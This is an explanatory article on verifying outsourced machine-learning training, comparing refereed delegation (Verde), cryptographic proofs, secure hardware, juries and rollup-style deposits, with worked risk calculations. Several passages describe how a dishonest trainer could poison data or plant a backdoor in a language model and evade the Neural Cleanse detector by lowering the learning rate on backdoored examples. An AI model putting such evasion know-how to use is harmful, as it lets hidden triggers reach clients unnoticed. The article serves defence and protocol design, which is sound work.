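# Incentives and honesty assumptions in dispute protocols for outsourced machine-learning training

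## How a dispute over a training run is settled

In outsourced machine-learning training, a client pays a provider, called a trainer, to run a training job on hardware the trainer owns. The client supplies a starting model, a dataset and a list of settings, and gets back the weights of the trained model. Together AI, Amazon SageMaker and several other services sell this kind of work, and some newer networks try to spread it over many machines whose owners nobody has vetted.

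A client who cannot run a training job cannot check the result by rerunning it. One alternative is refereed delegation, in which the client gives the same job to several trainers. If their results differ, a referee with very little computing power finds the first point at which the runs diverge, recomputes one small operation there, and rejects the trainer that got it wrong. The client then holds the correct model, provided that at least one trainer was honest, meaning that it ran the job as specified, returned the correct result and stayed to defend it in the dispute. The protocol does not ensure that this one-honest-trainer assumption holds, so fees, penalties and the choice of trainers have to.

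### Why a client would doubt the result

In this example, where all figures are invented, a client wants a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on the client's own data. An honest run costs a trainer $10,000 in computing, and the client pays each trainer $12,000. A dishonest trainer can produce a convincing fake for $1,000. An honest trainer therefore makes $2,000, while one who cheats and is not caught makes $11,000. The run has 8,000 training steps, each of which processes a small batch of data and then adjusts the model's weights.

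A trainer may have motives to cheat besides saving money. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, imagine an education start-up that pays a trainer to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the start-up's teaching material. The trainer might stop early to save work. It might also add data that spreads misinformation (data poisoning) or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. In their example, the backdoor promotes a political agenda on particular prompts.

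If the start-up tests the model it gets back, it will probably catch bad under-training, but tests are much weaker against backdoors, as *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) explains. Some detectors look for odd examples in the training data, but the start-up cannot know what data the trainer really used. Others look only at the finished model and rely on a guess about what a trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector for image classifiers, searches for a suspiciously small change to the input that flips the model's answer. Jia and colleagues found that a trainer could evade it just by lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) when training on the backdoored examples.

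It makes sense to check the training run as well as the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) defines the fine-tuning client's question precisely as whether the weights the provider returned are the ones that the agreed number of steps, with the agreed settings and dataset, would produce from a known starting model. If they are, the provider did not skip steps, add data or tamper with the weights. The model may still be bad, because an honest provider will train on any poisoned data in the client's own dataset.

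### Why run the job twice instead of proving it

A trainer could run the job once and attach a cryptographic proof, a short certificate that anyone could check in seconds. The client would then need neither a second trainer nor any assumption about honesty. This would be the better method if proofs were not so expensive to produce. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a proof at no less than 10,000 times that of running the program, so proving the illustrative $10,000 job would cost at least $100 million.

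Proofs have since become cheaper. In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved individual fine-tuning steps for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They describe the slowdown as roughly three orders of magnitude, but for the 3-billion-parameter model they measured about 137 times: 122 seconds to prove a step that takes 0.89 seconds to run. That excludes the 156 seconds their prover spends committing to the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), repeats the thousandfold figure and also lists a newer system that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step, for a model of unstated size. Even at 137 times, and assuming that an hour of proving costs the same as an hour of training, proving the illustrative job would cost about $1.4 million,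 compared with $12,000 for a second trainer.

Some researchers prove how well the finished model performs instead of proving the training run. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving the full training process takes too much computation at the scale of language models. In their scheme, the trainer commits to the finished model, an auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. This suits a client who cares about measured performance, but it offers little protection against a backdoor, since the auditor would have to pick a sequence that triggers it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (June 2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimated 500,000-fold overhead for existing methods, but argue that proving only sampled pieces of a run could reduce the trainer's overhead to a few percent.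 Nobody has built their design yet, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

Secure hardware adds little overhead by comparison. A trusted execution environment is a protected mode of a chip that signs a statement about the code it ran. The client has to trust the chip's maker, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that every guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

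Liu and Sharma (2026) describe in *Training Witnesses* what appears to be the most serious competitor to replication on price. The trainer keeps a signed log of every update to the weights, and the system replays a random sample of updates to check them against the log. On a run with a 2-billion-parameter model, this multiplied the running time by at most 1.19, which would add about $1,900 to the illustrative job. But the practical version depends on obfuscated software that runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can neither forge nor alter it. Replication instead requires the client to trust at least one of the people hired.

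### Refereed delegation

The crude way to use several trainers is to take a vote. The client hires three and keeps the result that two of them return. This requires an honest majority, and the client has to pay for a third run.

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed that a client can get the correct result as long as one server is honest, however many of the others cheat. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype for Windows programs that they tried on live cloud servers. Their method compares two runs of the same program. If the runs begin in the same state and end in different ones, there is a step that both enter in the same state and leave in different states. If the program is deterministic, at least one party computed that step wrongly, and a referee can tell who did by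 recomputing only that step. The referee finds the step by binary search, asking about the state halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. This takes 13 questions for 8,000 steps.

The states are far too large to send back and forth, since a language model's weights fill many gigabytes, so the parties exchange hashes instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 32 bytes, and the same file always gives the same string. The function is also collision resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) puts the probability that an attacker who computes for time *t* finds two inputs with the same *n*-bit hash at no more than *t*²/2ⁿ. For a 256-bit hash and 2⁸⁰ units of time, roughly a million billion billion, the bound is 2⁻⁹⁶. A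 trainer that has sent the hash of a file is therefore committed to that file and can no longer swap it for another.

A Merkle tree extends this to a long list of items. Each leaf is the hash of one item, and each node above is the hash of its two children, up to a single hash called the root. The root commits its sender to the whole list and allows a short proof that any single item is in it. For a list of 1,024 items, a party sends the item and the ten neighbouring hashes along its path to the root (320 bytes of hashes), and the referee recomputes the path and checks that it ends in the root. A cheater would have to find a collision to pass this check with an item that was never in the list.

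### Finding the first wrong step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed their protocol for ordinary processors, where a state is the content of memory and a step is one instruction. This model doesn't suit neural network training well, because one training step involves parallel arithmetic on billions of numbers. Arun and colleagues adapted the protocol to training in Verde, which they built at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised computing for machine learning and now uses Verde in one of its products. Verde searches first for the training step at which two trainers diverge, then for the operator within that step.

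The client must first specify the training job completely: the model's structure, its initial weights, the training data and their order, and the optimizer and its settings. The referee holds the same specification. Honest trainers must also get bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware, which ordinary GPU software does not ensure.

During the run, each trainer saves checkpoints containing the model's weights and the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages the optimizer uses to decide its next adjustment. The trainer keeps each checkpoint and commits to it with a hash. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its optimizer state on a desktop-class processor, so hashing after each of 8,000 steps would take about 33 hours. The trainers therefore save only a few checkpoints, say 20, at even intervals.

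In the example job, this means one checkpoint every 400 steps. Suppose one trainer is honest and the other starts cheating at step 5,130. Their final hashes differ, so the dispute opens.

1. Both trainers send the referee their 20 hashes. The lists agree up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
2. Both rerun those 400 steps from the checkpoint at 4,800, now saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. Their new lists agree at step 5,120 and differ at step 5,140.
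3. Both rerun those 20 steps and hash the state after each one. They agree after step 5,129 and differ after step 5,130.

So far, the referee has compared three short lists of hashes and computed nothing. The cheater can invent its hashes to influence which step the referee examines, but it cannot prevent the referee from finding a step to examine. Every list it sends must begin with a state that both trainers accept and end with one that they dispute, so the two trainers' lists must differ somewhere.

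Verde drops the binary search in favour of these longer lists, and there is a good reason to. With *N* checkpoints per level, each trainer reruns a fraction

1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … = 1/(*N* − 1)

of the job during a dispute. For *N* = 20 this is 5.3%, which Arun and colleagues give as under 6%. For *N* = 2, the binary search, the sum is 1, and each trainer would in effect run the whole job again. Hashes are so short that sending 20 of them at once costs next to nothing. In the illustrative dispute each trainer reruns 400 steps, then 20, then the disputed step once more for the second phase, 421 in all, at a cost of about $526.

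Saving more checkpoints reduces recomputation but takes more storage. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints per level take a few hundred gigabytes, while 100 take a few terabytes and cut the rerun to about 1% of the training run. These estimates count only the weights. The Adam optimizer also keeps a state twice as large as the weights, and a trainer needs both to resume a run, so full training requires about three times as much storage. A LoRA job needs much less, since the trainer can store the original weights once and save only the small added matrices at each checkpoint.

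### Finding the first wrong operator

Running all of step 5,130 is too much for the referee when the model is large, because the referee would have to fetch the checkpoint from before that step, which may be many gigabytes, and the step needs still more memory. The second phase therefore divides the step into operators, such as a single matrix multiplication or normalisation.

A training step is a graph of operators. It covers the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, the backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and the optimizer's update of the weights. All parties list the operators in the same fixed order. For each one, a trainer writes a record with the following fields:

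- the operators from which its inputs come
- the operators to which its outputs go
- the operation and its settings
- the hash of each input tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers)
- the hash of each output tensor

Each trainer hashes each record and builds a Merkle tree over the hashes. The root of this tree is the commitment the trainer gave for the checkpoint in the first phase, so the trainer cannot give one account while the referee looks for the disputed step and another while it looks for the disputed operator. Each trainer sends its sequence of record hashes to the referee, which checks that they produce the committed root and finds the first position where the two sequences differ. Both trainers then reveal their full records for that position.

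Since the records differ, at least one field differs, and Arun and colleagues distinguish three cases.

If the trainers disagree about the structure of the computation, meaning which operation belongs at the disputed step or how it connects to the others, the referee checks the client's specification without running any of the computation.

**An input hash differs.** The trainers agree on the operation but claim to have given it different numbers. If the input comes from the starting checkpoint, as a weight does, the referee asks each trainer for a Merkle proof that its input belongs to the checkpoint they agreed on, and only one can supply it. If the input comes from an earlier operator in the same step, the referee asks for that operator's record. The trainers agree on this record, because the disputed operator is the first on which they differ, so the referee checks which trainer's input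 hash matches the output hash in the record.

**An output hash differs.** The trainers agree on the operation and its inputs but claim different results. This is the only case in which the referee does arithmetic. It obtains the input tensors from the trainers, runs the operator and compares the result with the two claims. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes two orders of magnitude less computing than running the model. The largest operator in most transformers, the architecture behind current language models, breaks down into matrix-vector products that need dozens of megabytes each. The parties can split an operator further for a weaker referee.

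Each of the client's worries falls under one of these cases. For example, a trainer might lower the learning rate to hide a backdoor from Neural Cleanse. If its record shows the lowered rate, the record contradicts the specification or the agreed inputs. If the record shows the correct rate, the output is wrong for the inputs, and recomputation exposes the error. Poisoned examples appear as inputs that do not match the client's dataset, and skipped work appears as missing operators or false outputs. The referee can detect all of these without knowing what a backdoor looks like, which is a considerable advantage over inspecting the finished model.

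A cheater might also stop answering. Srivastava and colleagues, whose scheme uses a similar search between a trainer and an auditor, treat a trainer that withholds a requested hash past a deadline as having failed. Any working version needs a rule like this. Because a trainer that did the job correctly and then went offline would also lose, being honest has to include staying to defend the result.

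When there are more than two trainers, the client first groups those that returned the same result. The referee then settles disputes between the groups, one pair at a time or as a knockout tournament, until one result remains.

### What the guarantee covers

If the trainers return *k* different results and one comes from an honest trainer, Verde guarantees that the referee accepts that result and finds proof against each of the other *k* − 1. The honest trainer's commitments are correct at every step, so another trainer's commitments are also correct for as long as they match. At the first mismatch, the other trainer must be wrong, and the referee can verify this because the two trainers agree on every input to the disputed operation.

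By the same argument, the guarantee can fail when both trainers in a dispute are dishonest. The referee examines only the first disagreement and accepts everything before it unchecked. This is safe if one trainer is honest, but two dishonest trainers may have committed to the same poisoned step early in the run, and the referee will never examine it. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If every trainer is dishonest, the protocol still convicts *k* − 1 of them, but the client gets a wrong model from the one that is left. If they all return the same wrong model, *k* is 1 and there is no dispute.

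For a client with two trainers, the possibilities are these:

| Trainer A | Trainer B | Dispute | Model the client accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | None | Correct |
| Honest | Cheats | Yes, and B loses | Correct |
| Cheats | Cheats, with a different result | Yes, and at least one loses | Wrong |
| Cheats | Cheats, with the same result | None | Wrong |

A client who sees two matching results cannot tell whether both trainers ran the job honestly or both submitted the same fake. In the illustrative job, the bill is $24,000 either way. Catching one cheater also doesn't prove that the other trainer was honest. If both trainers got the disputed operator wrong, the referee may notice, because its own answer will match neither claim. But a trainer that got that operator right may still have cheated on an earlier step that both trainers accepted.

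Other replication-based methods have the same weakness. Jia and colleagues send stretches of a training run to several servers and look for updates that stand out from the rest. In an experiment where half the cloud providers were malicious, they identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. To do so, they assumed that the servers did not collude and that no two attackers used the same backdoor.

The protocol may not need outright honesty. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) extend refereed delegation from running programs to judging which of two models is better. They remark that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both provers are self-interested, as long as their goals are opposed. As evidence, they mention that real systems that reward truth-telling already use refereed delegation. But the assumption of opposed goals fails when two trainers can both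 profit from returning the same fake result.

Arun and colleagues leave the matter open in their closing discussion. They write that "a robust ecosystem of trainers is needed" to make an honest trainer likely. Its members must be unlikely to collude or to fail together, as they might if they all rented from the same data centre. They also write that "incentives are needed to compensate trainers" for both the original run and the work of the dispute, and suggest BoLD, a blockchain dispute protocol, as a possible template. Verde itself includes no payments, so in the illustrative dispute the honest trainer has to cover $526 of recomputation from its $2,000 profit unless somebody reimburses it.

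### Deposits and rollups

Most proposals for supplying those incentives start with a deposit, money that a participant locks up before taking part and can lose. Rollup documents call it a bond or a stake. Slashing means confiscating a deposit after proven misconduct. The referee's verdict makes slashing possible here because it proves that a specific trainer computed something wrongly. On a blockchain, the referee and the holder of the deposits can both be smart contracts, programs that the chain executes and that no single party can stop or alter.

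Much of the practical experience comes from optimistic rollups, which are blockchains that post their results to another chain, where the results stand unless someone proves them wrong within a set challenge period. The method for proving them wrong is derived from refereed delegation. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), for example, a referee leads two players through a binary search over hashes to find a single step whose starting state they agree on but whose result they dispute. The referee then recomputes that step.

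Deposits are of little use without some control over who participates. Sybil identities are several accounts that look independent but belong to one party. Suppose the two trainers in the illustrative job are Sybil identities. Their owner makes one fake result for $1,000 and submits it twice. The results match, so no dispute starts, and the owner collects $24,000 and gets both deposits back in full.

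## Who has to be honest

Refereed delegation needs one honest trainer, and in the illustrative job that trainer must be one of the two the client hired. *Specular* (2022), a paper on optimistic rollups, describes the same arrangement and assumes that the two servers do not collude.

In an optimistic rollup, anyone can become a validator, a party that recomputes the rollup's results and disputes the wrong ones. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the usual reasoning for assuming that at least one validator is honest. One honest validator can expose any number of liars, and a user who trusts nobody can ensure there is one by running a validator on a laptop. The fine-tuning client can't do this because it lacks the hardware.

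A training network could still let outsiders dispute results. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses outside challengers to check neural network computations and assumes that a challenger has about as much computing power as the provider it checks. An outsider would have to spend roughly $10,000 to find out whether the illustrative job contains anything to dispute. The assumption that there is one honest party somewhere is therefore much less reassuring for training than for a rollup, because that party must also choose to check this particular job.

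### One honest trainer or an honest majority

Suppose the client draws trainers independently and at random from a large pool in which 20% are dishonest. The 20% is invented, like the other figures in this example. Suppose also that all dishonest trainers return the same fake result, which is the worst case for a client who takes a vote.

With a reliable referee, the client gets a wrong model only if every trainer is dishonest. If each trainer independently has a 20% chance of being dishonest, the chance of this is 0.2² = 4% with two trainers, 0.8% with three and 0.03% with five.

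A vote goes wrong whenever more than half of the trainers are dishonest. The chance that exactly *i* of *n* trainers are dishonest is

C(*n*, *i*) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trainers out of *n*. With three trainers, the vote fails if two or three are dishonest:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

With five, it fails if three, four or five are dishonest:

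10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 5.8%

A vote among five trainers is riskier than two trainers with a referee. A vote would need seven trainers to be less risky (3.3%), and the client would pay $84,000 in fees instead of $24,000.

The comparison becomes more lopsided as the pool gets worse. These are the chances for five trainers:

| Dishonest share of the pool | All five dishonest | Majority of the five dishonest |
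|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 68.3% |

When most of the pool is dishonest, adding voters makes a vote less reliable, but each extra trainer still reduces the risk under refereed delegation. *Game of Coding* (2026), a paper on decentralised machine learning, lists this resilience to a dishonest majority among the strengths of optimistic verification, the approach behind optimistic rollups.

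These figures depend on what the 20% is a share of. If the pool consists of 1,000 accounts, 200 of them dishonest, an attacker who registers another 800 raises the dishonest share to 1,000 out of 1,800, and the chance that both hired trainers are dishonest from 4% to 31%. The calculation also assumes that each trainer's honesty is independent of the others', which fails if trainers share an owner or a data centre.

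### Where the majority comes back

The 4% figure is based on the assumption that the referee is reliable. Arun and colleagues allow the client to be the referee. The client wants the correct model, but it also owes its trainers $12,000 each and might like to avoid paying, so trainers would have to trust it to rule against its own financial interest.

A smart contract has no such interest. However, the virtual machine that runs Ethereum's contracts has no native support for the floating-point numbers that neural networks use, and Arun and colleagues left building a referee for it to future work. When they announced Verde, they also mentioned "a jury of verifiers", which needs an honest majority because it decides by vote.

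Suppose the client in the example hires two trainers and draws a jury of five from the same pool. Dishonest jurors always vote for the fake. There are three possibilities:

- Both trainers are honest (0.8² = 64%). There is no dispute, and the client gets the correct model.
- Both are dishonest (0.2² = 4%). The client gets a wrong model whatever the jury does.
- One is honest and one is not (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%). The jury decides, and 5.8% of the time most of its members are dishonest.

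The chance of a wrong result is therefore 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.058, or about 5.9%, and nearly a third of that comes from the jury.

Hiring more trainers soon stops helping. With the same jury of five, the risk is 3.6% for three trainers and 3.9% for five, because a larger group is more likely to include a cheater, which makes it more likely that the jury will decide the result. A larger jury is a better remedy, but only if most of the jury pool is honest. It adds fairly little computation, since each juror recomputes only one operator. With 21 jurors, the chance of a dishonest majority falls to about 0.1%, and the overall risk for two trainers returns to 4.0%.

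Some protocols that appear to need only one honest challenger also end in a vote. In TAO, a dispute narrows to a single operator, as it does in Verde, but honest participants' GPUs may compute slightly different outputs for that operator, so the protocol has to allow some tolerance. It can use a worst-case bound derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, which needs no vote but is loose. Yao and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and could change its prediction to one they chose in up to 2.4% of attempts without exceeding the bound. They never succeeded against tighter limits based on measurements of real GPUs, but applying those limits requires a committee with an honest majority.

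*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no second trainer. One provider trains the model, then a committee replays randomly chosen stretches of the run and votes on whether to accept it. The scheme relies on an honest majority of the committee both for this vote and for verifying the tolerance, which is calibrated beforehand. *OVIG* leaves the method of choosing the committee to other protocols.

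For a committee of five from the illustrative pool, the chance that a dishonest provider faces a dishonest majority is 0.2 × 0.058, or 1.2%. This is lower than the 4% for two trainers, but the committee replays only a sample of the run. If it replays a tenth and the provider tampered with a single stretch, it will miss the tampering nine times out of ten. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit to deter providers from taking that chance, so they also have to assume that providers are rational.

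In *MAGNET*, a design for a decentralised training network, Kim and Park (2026) have a quorum of a "bootstrap notary panel" decide challenges during the network's early operation. Each notary must post a bond. Kim and Park had tested this code but not yet deployed it on a public network. They calculate that cheating doesn't pay if the expected penalty is large enough, but acknowledge that this depends on the panel's integrity. The dependence is serious because a corrupt quorum could also confiscate an honest trainer's deposit.

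Even a smart contract relies on the honest-majority assumption, because the participants who maintain its blockchain can corrupt or block its decisions if enough of them collude. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Threshold Adversary* (2019) explains that blockchains measure this majority by share of a limited resource rather than by number of participants. For Bitcoin the resource is computing power, and for proof-of-stake chains such as Ethereum it is money that participants have locked up. The binomial calculation therefore doesn't apply, and security depends on how much it would cost to acquire control of the chain. For a large chain, this is far more than anyone could gain from faking a $10,000 fine-tuning job.

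A contract seems preferable to a jury wherever the contract can run the disputed operator. *Trust-efficient design*, a post on the research forum of the rollup Arbitrum, argues that if a failure in either of two components would be equally harmful, both should depend on the same parties, because two separate groups give the system two ways to fail. A client whose trainers keep their deposits on a blockchain already depends on that chain, so using a jury instead of a contract on the same chain would add people the client has to trust.

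### How many, and out of how many

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a way to compare such assumptions in a 2020 essay, later reposted as HackerNoon's *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*. He asks how many participants must behave as expected (*M*) and how many there are altogether (*N*). Most of his categories have a counterpart in outsourced training:

| Model | What it requires | Example |
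|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | One particular party behaves | A single trainer whose work nobody checks |
| *N* of *N* | Everybody behaves | A run split between several trainers, with no checks |
| *N*/2 of *N* | A majority behaves | A vote, a jury, the blockchain beneath a contract |
| Few of *N* | A small fixed number behave | Checks that a blockchain's data is available |
| 1 of *N* | Any one participant behaves | Refereed delegation |
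| 0 of *N* | Nobody else needs to behave | A cryptographic proof that the client checks |

*M* should be small and *N* large. The illustrative job has a small *M* but also a small *N*, since it needs one honest trainer out of only two. One system can also fall into two categories. Buterin classes anything based on fraud proofs, which optimistic rollups use to expose wrong results, as 1 of *N*. But he rates the safety of an optimistic rollup as *N*/2 of *N*, because a majority of the underlying chain could still steal users' money.

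In his essay, he also asks why the participants would behave honestly. He considers searching for fraud slightly altruistic by default, and more so when checking takes a lot of computation. That is discouraging for training, where a check can take as much computation as the job itself.

It also matters what happens if the honesty assumption fails. Buterin distinguishes safety failures, in which something happens that the system should have prevented, from liveness failures, in which users temporarily can't do what they want. In outsourced training, accepting a wrong model is a safety failure, and a dispute that drags on is a liveness failure. A safety failure may be worse in training than on a blockchain, because a client may never discover that its model has a backdoor.

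One honest party may be enough to keep results correct (safety) but not to produce them on time (liveness). In *Best of Both Worlds*, Teixeira criticizes some newer rollup designs on these grounds, because they require an honest validator to refute every false claim separately. If the only honest validator has a hundredth of the computing power needed to do so, the results stay correct but the chain runs at a hundredth of its intended speed. A training client could face similar delays if its one honest trainer had to defeat many fake trainers one at a time.

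### What good intentions do not cover

According to *Trust-efficient design*, "honest" is shorthand for a party that aims to do the right thing, is able to do it and is willing to put in the effort. In outsourced training, a party's ability to do the right thing depends partly on other people.

If the client's specification leaves out the random seed, for example, two honest trainers can return different models, and the referee has no sound basis for choosing between them. Su and colleagues have the client publish the full specification before training, along with hashes of the dataset and the starting model. The files are also public, and their protocol offers no data privacy during disputes. A client with confidential data may not accept this. But if it shows the data only to the trainers it hires, no outsider can check the job, and *N* stays at two.

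The trainer must also defend its result itself, or at least choose who does. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), a paper on a dispute protocol for rollups, describes an attack on the original form of refereed delegation. A dishonest player submits the correct result, then deliberately answers the referee's questions wrongly so that the correct result loses. This could happen in a training dispute if the client grouped trainers by their final result and let a dishonest one answer for the group. Dave prevents the attack by making each player commit to the whole history of the computation from the start, so that any honest player can take over the defence. This protection requires hashing the state after every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

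An honest trainer's answers must also arrive on time, and when the referee is a contract, an attacker might try to keep them off the blockchain. Nehab and colleagues assume that an attacker on Ethereum can delay any set of transactions for up to a week in total, either in one stretch or in several shorter ones, and they set the challenge period to match. Teixeira argues that quicker disputes would not make a shorter period safe, because if results became final within hours, the attacker would only need to block one crucial message for that long.

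The illustrative dispute requires about six messages from each trainer, three to find the disputed step and three to settle the operator. If every message had a one-week deadline, the dispute could last six weeks. Rollup protocols usually avoid this by giving each player a single time allowance for all its messages, like a chess clock.

Finally, the honest trainer must be able to afford the disputes. Suppose the client hires five trainers, and four of them return different fakes. If the honest trainer has to face them one at a time, and each dispute concerns a different part of the run, it pays $526 four times. The total, $2,105, is more than its $2,000 profit. It would still make sense to finish the disputes, because its $12,000 fee depends on winning, but a trainer that expected this would turn down the job.

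Nehab and colleagues define one honest player as a unit of resources, "not as an individual agent". They adapt Buterin's scheme so that *N* is the total amount of resources and *M* is the amount used to defend the correct result. The resources are transaction fees, computing power and deposits, which they assume all have prices and can be exchanged for one another. A well-meaning trainer that runs out of money during a dispute therefore does not satisfy the honesty assumption, while several small participants can satisfy it by pooling their resources.

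Under this definition, a protocol is not 1 of *N* if the defenders must always hold some fixed fraction of the total resources. Nehab and colleagues point out that the designers of such a protocol can either keep that total small, which limits who can take part, or require honest players to raise more money whenever the attacker does.

### A checklist for assessors

Su and colleagues number their six assumptions, from commitments that nobody can alter to participants who maximise their profit. This makes OVIG unusually easy to assess. The documentation of any protocol for outsourced training should state at least the following:

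- How many trainers must be honest, and whether they must be among those hired or can be anyone.
- Whether the pool consists of accounts, verified owners or money, and what prevents one party from entering it many times.
- Which owners, data centres or other suppliers the hired trainers may share.
- Who acts as referee. For a jury or committee, this includes its size, the way its members are chosen and the share of them that must be honest. For a contract, it includes the blockchain.
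- Whether honest results must match exactly. If not, who sets the tolerance, and who checks it?
- Who holds the dataset, starting model and full specification, for how long, and who else may see them.
- The deadline for each answer, the longest delay an attacker could cause, and the penalty for answering late.
- Who may defend a result that several trainers submitted.
- The most that an honest trainer could have to spend or lock up before anyone reimburses it.
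- Whether participants are supposed to be honest regardless of money, or only because honesty pays. In the second case, the documentation should give the payments.
- What happens to the client if each assumption fails, and whether the client would notice.

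## Choosing trainers that do not fail together

A second trainer reduces the client's risk from 20% to 4% only if the two trainers fail independently. If both rent machines in the same data centre and an intruder there tampers with every training run, the second trainer adds no protection. Engineers use the term "common cause" for an event or component that makes several parties fail together.

A simple formula adds common causes to the calculation:

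*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*ᵏ

Here *P* is the chance that no trainer returns the correct model, *c* is the chance that a shared failure affects all of them, *f* is the dishonest share of the pool, and *k* is the number of trainers the client hires. The first term covers the jobs in which the shared failure happens. The second covers the remaining jobs, in which the client still gets no correct model if all *k* trainers are dishonest.

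If *c* is 1%, an invented figure, and the dishonest share is 20% as before, the risk with two trainers is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or 5.0%. It falls to 1.8% with three trainers and 1.03% with five, but never below 1%, however many the client hires.

Spreading trainers across hosts, the companies whose machines they use, works better than adding more trainers. Suppose that *c* applies to each host separately, so that each has an independent 1% chance of failing. A trainer alone at its host then fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2, or 20.8%, and *k* such trainers all fail with probability 0.208ᵏ.

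| Trainers | Fees | Risk if all use one host | Risk if each uses a different host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $24,000 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 3 | $36,000 | 1.8% | 0.90% |
| 5 | $60,000 | 1.03% | 0.04% |

With two trainers, the choice of host hardly matters, because dishonesty is a much bigger danger than a 1% chance of shared failure. With five, using separate hosts cuts the client's risk by a factor of about 26. Partial separation also helps. If two of three trainers share a host and the third uses another, the risk is 0.0496 × 0.208, or 1.03%. Five trainers at one host carry the same risk and cost $24,000 more.

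Nobody knows the value of *c* in the formula. A network that completed 299 jobs without a shared failure could rule out a *c* above 1% with 95% confidence, but somebody would have to know the correct result of every job, since trainers that all return the same wrong model look just like trainers that all return the correct one. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for safety-critical software, where failures are supposed to be extremely rare. A client can still look for components that its trainers share.

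### How a shared failure looks to the client

| What the trainers share | How they could fail together | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The owner submits one fake under two names | Matching wrong models |
| Data centre | The power fails | Nothing |
| Cloud account | An intruder adds the same poisoned data to both runs | Matching wrong models |
| Software image (the packaged system a machine starts from) | A faulty driver corrupts numbers at random | Different wrong models |
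| Library | A bug miscalculates one operation | Matching wrong models |
| Jurisdiction | A court orders trainers in that country to stop | Nothing |

An outage is the least harmful of these. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted many unrelated companies' services for hours. A client whose trainers all went down that day would have noticed and could have waited or hired others. An outage during a dispute is more dangerous, because it can make the honest trainer miss a deadline and lose.

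The worst case is when all the trainers return the same wrong model, because no dispute starts. Refereed delegation encourages trainers to share software, which can cause this failure, because it needs honest trainers to return bit-for-bit identical results. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs do arithmetic in the same order. If every trainer uses RepOps and it has a bug, they all return the same faulty model. A referee that also uses RepOps would confirm the faulty result if asked to check it.

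If two trainers return different wrong models, a dispute starts, but neither trainer should win it. Suppose a faulty driver corrupts trainer A's run at step 1,000 and trainer B's at step 3,000. The referee finds the first disagreement, at step 1,000, and correctly rules against A. B wins, so the client accepts B's model even though it was corrupted at step 3,000.

It makes sense to estimate *c* separately for outages and for wrong models, because a 1% chance of an undetected backdoor may be a reason not to outsource the job, while the same chance of a few days' delay is a nuisance.

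### Independent work, shared mistakes

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people separately write versions of the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project.

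A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

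Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

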